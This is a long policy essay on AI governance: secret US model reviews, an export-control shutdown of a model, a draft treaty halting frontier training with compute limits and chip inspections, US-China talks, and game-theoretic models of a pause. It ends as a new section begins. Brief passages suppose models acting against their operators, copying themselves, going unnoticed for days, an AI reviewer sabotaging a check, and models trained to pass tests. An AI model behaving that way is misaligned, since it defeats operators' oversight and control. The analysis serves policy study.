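The administration finished its framework for reviewing AI models by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose a review's results, or even whether one took place. In June, officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit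 as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report on leaked details of the framework, which reportedly covers closed models, exempts open-source ones, and limits employees' use of their own company's new model during the 30-day review. If the report is right, the limit on employees could matter more than the delay to release, because it would briefly restrict the developer's use of the finished model to build the next one.

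The exemption for open-source models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open-source model after its release, so a review beforehand is the last chance to catch a problem.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's records and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it made in September.

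The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British government's AI Security Institute until American officials have tested them. The Greek site Enikos reported this, citing Politico, in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The British institute tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. Early tests by a second government can catch problems the first one missed, so the request may make it easier for a dangerous model to be released.

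Governments have good reasons to keep some details of their model reviews secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, and suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Developers would then know when a review applies without getting help to cheat on it. Export rules on encryption worked much like this for decades, and companies could tell from published key lengths when the rules applied.

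### What the government could and could not stop

The June order showed how quickly the government can act against an AI model. In under seven hours, it removed a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. By comparison, Florida's request for an order against OpenAI was still waiting for a ruling about seven weeks after the state filed it. The June order required no vote or hearing, and Kessler said it did not even require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

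The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Fable 5 had one because it ran on servers controlled by an American company that chose to obey. An open-weight model running on thousands of private computers has no such chokepoint.

The order restricted access to two models. Anthropic kept the weights, continued selling its older models and could still train stronger ones. If Fable 5 had been acting against its operators inside the company's own systems, cutting off customers would not have stopped it.

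The original export control order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, and Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. A similar order covering weights and training methods could slow development considerably at a company with many foreign researchers. It would also encourage those researchers to take their knowledge home, where an American order could not stop them from using it.

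The administration's record in using this power is poor. It set no public threshold beforehand and gave customers no warning. Critics also suspected revenge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a judge struck down that designation in August. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans at the time for similar controls on comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the theory that this was only about Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Officials' motives remain uncertain.

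Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require them to show a judge their evidence within days. This would be nearly as fast as the June order but harder to use against a company the president dislikes.

### Whether Chinese developers gained

RANE warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory in both developing and selling AI. There seems to be no published measurement of how much those companies have actually gained.

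Chinese developers probably gained little technically from the shutdown. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, roughly a tenth of the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated China would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. This comparison overstates the loss, because Anthropic could keep developing new models throughout. The shutdown may have slowed Chinese developers slightly, because they could not train their own models on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic has often accused companies such as DeepSeek of training on its models' answers.

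A commercial gain is more plausible. A foreign business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to keep an alternative that Washington can't switch off, such as a downloadable Chinese model. The number of customers who switched, and whether they came back in July, would be a better test of RANE's warning than the length of the shutdown. American companies could also lose more sales from a routine 30-day review than they did from the June order, because the review would apply to every major new model.

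## An international agreement to halt development

An American ban, court order or export control leaves developers in other countries free to continue. To bind them, governments would have to agree on a halt, starting with the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft of such a treaty in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with precedents, mostly from arms control.

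### What the draft treaty would require

The draft prohibits artificial superintelligence, defined as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test an AI for that ability, so most of the articles restrict the large training runs, chips and research a developer would need to build one. An unauthorised training run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developer claimed a harmless purpose.

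The United States and China would form an Executive Council that would act only by consensus and that other powers might join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose the detailed limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

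The rules for training depend on how much computation a developer uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set it below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin for uncertainty and for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as guesses. The rule for older models covers the 50 to 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but it could forbid major upgrades. Today's chatbots would stay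 in use, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The earlier estimate of 18 days for 10²² assumed slower, more precise arithmetic. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid monitoring but would struggle to complete a prohibited run.

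Governments would also ban research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training across small sites, or improving AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a halt would fail without it because better algorithms would keep improving AI. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

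Countries would normally respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. That member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could do the same to countries that had left the treaty or never joined.

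Precedents for using force to halt a country's technology development include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. An air strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so military force is a believable threat mainly against weaker countries.

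### Finding and inspecting the chips

Large groups of chips are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Governments would require owners to report their chips and compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors would visit any site that used a suspicious amount of power, including aluminium smelters, to check that it had not been converted into a data centre.

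Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest clusters that the treaty covers would take about two years, but the treaty's own text gives countries 120 days to find them all.

Most AI chips are in relatively few sites, so inspectors would quickly account for most of the world's stock, but the danger depends on how many they miss. By the calculation used earlier for the EU's threshold, about 290 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000, so inspectors could overlook a site large enough for a prohibited run. With the algorithms of 2025, such a run would produce a model somewhat behind that year's best. A secret team that had also found better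 algorithms would be much more worrying.

New chips are easier to follow because few factories can make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

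Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does, so a data centre with only slow cables between its chips could run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the work the operator declared to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Chips that can securely report their own use, which would allow inspectors to leave, are probably two to five years away.

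A member that suspected a secret site could request a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to open the site. But the Executive Council would have to agree by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested such an inspection. The American and Chinese governments would therefore depend heavily on their own spies and satellites, as the draft allows.

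### Checking on research

Research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Useful experiments may need no more than eight H100s, and nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. But probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Most of them would obey a ban, and investors would stop paying for the work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

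The paper lists 28 ways to detect or prevent the rest. Known AI companies would get the closest attention. Auditors could work there full-time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of a banned method, which would protect trade secrets. Researchers might have to register their plans, submit papers for review before publication and use computers that record their activity. In the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their own phones.

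Much of this would fall on people who had done nothing wrong, and it could still fail. An employee might trick the AI reviewer, or the reviewer might sabotage the check.

Governments would look for secret projects using intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. They could also reward whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010 under a similar scheme. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would find more secret projects than any other method. Governments would also find it hard to abuse whistleblower schemes, whereas they could use some of the other methods for political repression.

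Another approach would make secret research less useful. Inspectors would check training runs at declared data centres for methods that nobody knew before the halt. A hidden team that discovered a better algorithm could then use it only on hidden chips, because inspectors would detect it in a run at a declared site.

That check fails if the team has a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It will get worse once AI can do the research without people, because a secret project would have few employees who might talk, and anyone with enough chips could add researchers by copying the AI. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft when AI models seemed unable to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models now help to build their successors, so a treaty signed today would probably also have to control what finished models do. Inspectors might screen every request and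 answer for banned research, or restrict chips to running approved models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small hidden site could escape both controls.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Before lifting it, governments might wait until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. The 2025 statement against superintelligence similarly requires "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Neither text explains how to measure that consensus.

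Some AI companies hope that AI will do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because a system weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem and a stronger one may not be trustworthy.

Earlier treaties don't offer much guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specified a goal that would end the treaty once met. Most set a time limit or let members leave after giving notice, and several important members have left. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested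 a nuclear bomb three years later.

Finke compared seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on training. The ratings below cover how well each method reflects the danger, how easily governments could verify it, and how much freedom it leaves them.

| When to relax the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
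| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium |
| When a member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Once a single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| After enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Under conditions agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

Governments could make the end of a halt depend on progress in safety, which tracks the danger best, but they would have to define that progress. They could ask a council of experts to judge it, or require a capable model that professional testers cannot trick into doing harm. A period without incidents is easier to recognise, but it is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

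Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. The idea comes from the ozone treaties. Governments committed to research in 1985 and adopted binding limits two years later, whereas an AI treaty would have limits from the start.

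Finke would also let members leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty buying enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and respond. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing country hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. These terms would give everyone else more warning, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to obey them.

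Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But developers who expected the limit to expire would spend those years preparing to resume, as Finke acknowledges. A government that wanted to resume could also refuse any conditions or extension.

### Intrusion, power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has risks beyond its economic costs and the loss of the American lead. It could expose secrets to inspectors, and governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and gathers AI chips in places they can control. But Scher and colleagues think having no treaty would be worse, because a company might build a superintelligence that obeys the company's orders, and perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology ever made. To limit abuse, they suggest giving inspectors narrow powers and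 requiring them to be open about how they use those powers.

This reply persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks AI will be a normal technology would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The treaty would itself concentrate power, since the American and Chinese governments could decide what AI everyone else may train.

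Inspections are also a problem for governments, because neither American nor Chinese officials would want the other country's inspectors inside their military data centres. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, which would make it easier to sign but leave an obvious place to hide a secret project.

The benefits lost in a halt lasting decades could be very large. If AI could cure diseases as quickly as Amodei expects, many people would die whom it could have saved, even with existing models and specialised medical tools still in use. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every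 task. Most of the researchers put the chance lower, and the case for a treaty that gives up so much weakens as the estimate falls.

### Diplomacy in autumn 2026

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will to sign their proposed treaty. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and suggest starting with easier steps. The United States and China could issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries could then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs, before negotiating any limits.

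Explaining the danger of AI to leaders is evidently not always enough to persuade them to restrain it. World leaders heard the warnings at the United Nations in September 2026, where President Trump told the General Assembly on the 22nd that he would not hold back a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has often called a hoax.

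The next day Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Security Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it, Scripps News reported. Altman called even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe unacceptable, but asked for international safety standards and fast reporting of incidents, not a halt. Amodei suggested starting with a measure that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept companies' claims that they are trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices."

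President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week. Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

A White House fact sheet on that summit announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps as part of an eight-point consensus, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time.

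Neither step limits AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. Finke cites an estimate that puts the lead at about seven months. A president who believes the lead is larger will think that a halt would give up a larger advantage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under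 human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower, better-documented agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their official accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said so before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

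A government could keep both the nuclear and military promises while training a superintelligence. The incident channel is closer to the early steps Scher and colleagues propose, but it is for reporting accidents after they happen. The two governments have not publicly agreed to warn each other before large training runs, and Trump has ruled out the limits that would come next.

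## Whether rival countries would keep to a halt

Many people who think AI is dangerous still oppose a national halt because they expect other countries to continue developing it. The strongest version of this objection accepts that superintelligence could be a catastrophe. If the United States stopped and China did not, China might build it, perhaps only months later and with less care. Americans would then face the same danger with less say in the outcome, and an authoritarian government would control the technology.

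Amodei gives this as his first reason for opposing a pause. Anthropic adds that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could replace them. Anthropic would profit from staying ahead, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

A Chinese official could make much the same case against stopping first, since American developers lead the field and their agents have already broken into outside systems. If both governments reason this way, both keep going, like Alder and Birch in the earlier table. The objection also assumes that the rival could soon take the lead, which depends on how far behind it is and how much it has been learning from the leader.

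### The lead and the catch-up time

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts the gap at six or seven months, but suggests the true lead is about two months longer because American companies hold back their best models. A Stanford report put the performance gap at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), but a small difference in test scores can still take months to close.

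The estimates in months show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, or catch-up time, which is harder to estimate because nobody has seen the leader stop.

The two would be about equal if Chinese developers made all their progress independently, but they learn a lot from American models, partly through distillation. CNAS, the Washington think tank that estimated chip smuggling, points out that distillation also saves their scarce chips for other work, and that once one Chinese company has copied an American model, others can copy the copy (CNAS 2026). Developers who are behind can also read published research and buy training data for less a few months later.

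ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, though distillation seems to cut that lead roughly in half. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that learning from the leader probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute, since the follower still has to work out which methods matter and then spend months training a model.

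If the United States halted, China would therefore lose much of the help it receives. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up. The one-year figure is a rough judgement from a group that favours slowing down, and it is twice the six months that Scher and colleagues expected. The group argues that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei also thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

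The newsletter mtslive's *America First* suggests that slowing American developers might slow everyone, even without a treaty, though its author calls this speculation. Anthropic has begun to hide its models' full reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, the company says early evidence suggests this cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If such defences last, Chinese developers will either fall further behind or learn to manage without this data, and in the second case an American halt would slow them less.

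### Why the last part of the gap takes longest

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled what happens when a leader stops. In the simplest version, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δG

where a is what it achieves through its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. As the gap shrinks there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the catch-up time in months is

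T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose a follower is 100 points behind the frontier, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, and at that rate it would reach the frontier in six months. But it gains only about 10 points a month when 50 remain, and little more than 3.4 near the end. By the formula, it catches up in 12 months, twice the apparent lead.

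Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI improves and compute grows. It takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The model fits both only if diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at the start, a percentage nobody has measured.

In this model, a leader that paused alone for 12 months and kept doing safety research would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length would reduce it to 27%, so the leader could get most of the benefit of the first year alone. These figures assume the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, a lone pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

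### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

A longer pause needs both countries to take part, and each has to believe it could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan assumes that both stop making AI more capable but keep adding chips, so that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. After 24 months, each country has 16 times the compute it started with, and a secret programme would do its own research four times as fast. The gap between the countries is unchanged, but the one behind could now close it in 5.74 months.

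The incentives resemble those in the earlier table for Alder and Birch. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats undetected until it has caught up gets 3.2, while the country still pausing gets 0.6. If the pausing country finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of exposing the cheat in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. Cheating does not pay if

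3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1 × (1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>) ≤ 2.5

which requires a 32% chance of exposure, or m of at least 0.383/w. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the two countries need.

Monitoring also costs each country 27m, on the same scale as the other scores. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is therefore possible only while

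w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

The table compares the cost of enough monitoring with that gain of 1.5, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

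Catch-up time falls below the 6.89 months needed to respond at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until at least month 31.8. The example stops there because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that started cheating later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need almost 14 months to respond. Catch-up time is only 12 months at the start, so they would never agree.

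If countries monitored each other just enough to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Governments that feared extinction would presumably want the extra protection, and might value cooperation enough to pay for it.

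### What the dates depend on

Month 18.9 is an illustrative result, not a forecast. Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring as examples, and assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Different choices change the date substantially.

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
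| The follower's time to respond also shrinks as compute grows | Month 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower is still six months behind but gets only 41% of its initial progress from diffusion | Month 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

The last two rows weaken the case for relying on China's dependence. A follower that keeps pace mainly through its own research doesn't slow down much as it approaches the frontier, which leaves less time to respond.

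Whether a halt would hold also depends on how dangerous the governments think AI is. If they put the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, as in the scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable, and cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If they put the chance at 25%, the threat would be believable from the start, but they would value a pause so little that agreement would fail almost immediately.

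Gan also assumes that being overtaken for a while is disastrous. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the final level first, in month 39.6, because the follower would have nobody left to copy. If finishing first matters most, the rival-country objection is weaker than it looks. However, even when cooperation is possible, both countries may race simply because each expects the other to.

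### Plan A and a five-year pause

The AI Futures Project published a much longer plan, "Plan A", in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by slowing research and making companies more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

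Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that officials would use sales records to trace an estimated 98.5% of AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The other 1.5% could still matter, because if the world has several million of these chips, tens of thousands would be untraced, many times the number needed to reach the EU's threshold in 100 days.

In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, less than a third of a five-year pause, and compute grows almost ninefold in that time. But Plan A would slow the growth of compute to between about 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034, according to figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. At those rates, the same growth would take between three and nine years, so cooperation might last for the whole pause.

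However, Plan A would make the two countries more evenly matched, which would shorten the time to respond. All new algorithms would be public. Forethought reports that by 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be far better placed to win a race than it is today.

### Compute stored up for later

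The chips that countries add during a pause would also make any later race faster. Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports Plan A, calls them "dry tinder". It puts the start of the software pause at about 2030, earlier than the full pause that Gan describes. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes recursive self-improvement about five times as fast.

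If each tenfold increase makes self-improvement five times as fast, a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times as fast in 2033. By 2040 it would run about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also start using every published algorithm that the agreement had banned.

If an ordinary AI race would almost certainly kill everyone, a pause that lets chips accumulate and so leads to a faster race later adds little danger. But if the risk without a pause is 10% and progress would be gradual, such a pause might make things much worse.

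The AI Futures Project proposes letting the United States and China each destroy the other's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. If either side cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres.

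Forethought doubts that anyone could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that a president would order the response. If the United States cheated, the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage China from destroying American data centres, since China would then lose its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that depended on robots, and the United States might already have copied its new model elsewhere.

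Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. This would remove most of the stored-up compute and, in Gan's model, the main reason the time to respond shrinks. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Developers might also get more capability from systems whose reasoning people can't read, rather than from larger models that reason in plain language. Governments could add chips later if the freeze went badly, but few would agree to destroy chips they had already built.

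### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also deter each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. A rival's spies could first tamper with a training run. If that failed, the rival could hack the data centre or its power supply, and finally attack the data centre physically. Governments would make the threat clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

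Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The centre's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, has asked the US government to gather more intelligence on foreign AI projects and develop cyberweapons that could deter the riskiest ones.

The proposal has a large advantage over a treaty because nobody has to sign anything. But a government has to know when to strike. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that this kind of deterrence is much weaker than nuclear deterrence, partly because rivals can't see clearly how close a project is to success. A breakthrough in algorithms is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it may look like ordinary work in a data centre.

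Sabotage may also gain little time. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed and went on enriching uranium, and an AI developer can restore a damaged model from a backup. Destroying a data centre would cause a longer delay, but analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, have warned that such attacks could escalate. A government might start a war because it mistook a commercial training run for a bid for dominance.

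Hendrycks has answered that deterrence doesn't require a precise red line, since nuclear powers leave theirs vague too. They do, but they mostly threaten to retaliate after an attack, while the threat against a rival's AI project requires a government to attack first because of a forecast. The threat is probably most useful as a reason to accept inspections, which would let a country show that it isn't doing anything that would justify an attack.

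### Whether the race is partly a belief

A country that thinks the first to build superintelligence will win everything has a strong reason to cheat on a halt. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this belief, common among American officials and think tanks, is driving the competition. Officials, like company executives, would be less tempted to cheat if they took the danger more seriously, and in Gan's model they would need less monitoring. Talks could change such beliefs.

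Some evidence suggests that China is not pursuing the same goal in AI as the United States. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as more concerned with efficiency and making their own chips, and China as stronger in robots and other physical uses of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy of staying close behind on models and winning on applications, though China could change its strategy once it catches up.

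Chinese leaders have also spoken about the danger. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that without working brakes, nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence. His remark and President Xi's calls for human control are compatible with a halt but don't offer one. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that Xi committed China to open-source AI in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, and asks whether Beijing could catch a dangerous model before a company released it.

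Chinese officials have reason to suspect American motives. Amodei's September plan called for a slowdown but kept export controls on China in place. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as calling the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. An American offer that restrained both countries equally would better test China's position, but Washington does not appear to have made one.

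## Shutting down an AI system that is already out of control

Laws, lawsuits and treaties mostly aim to keep companies from building a dangerous system. If a system is already acting against its operator's intentions, people have to stop it within hours or days. They must notice the behaviour, find out which system is responsible and where it is running, and get a decision from someone with the power to shut it down. Then they must cut off its access to chips, revoke its passwords, look for copies and repair whatever it changed.

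An operator can fairly easily switch off a model running on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. A model that had copied itself to machines with many different owners would be far harder to stop. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government disclosed in 2026 all involved models running on their operators' own servers, yet several of these incidents went unnoticed for days or months.

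### Noticing the behaviour

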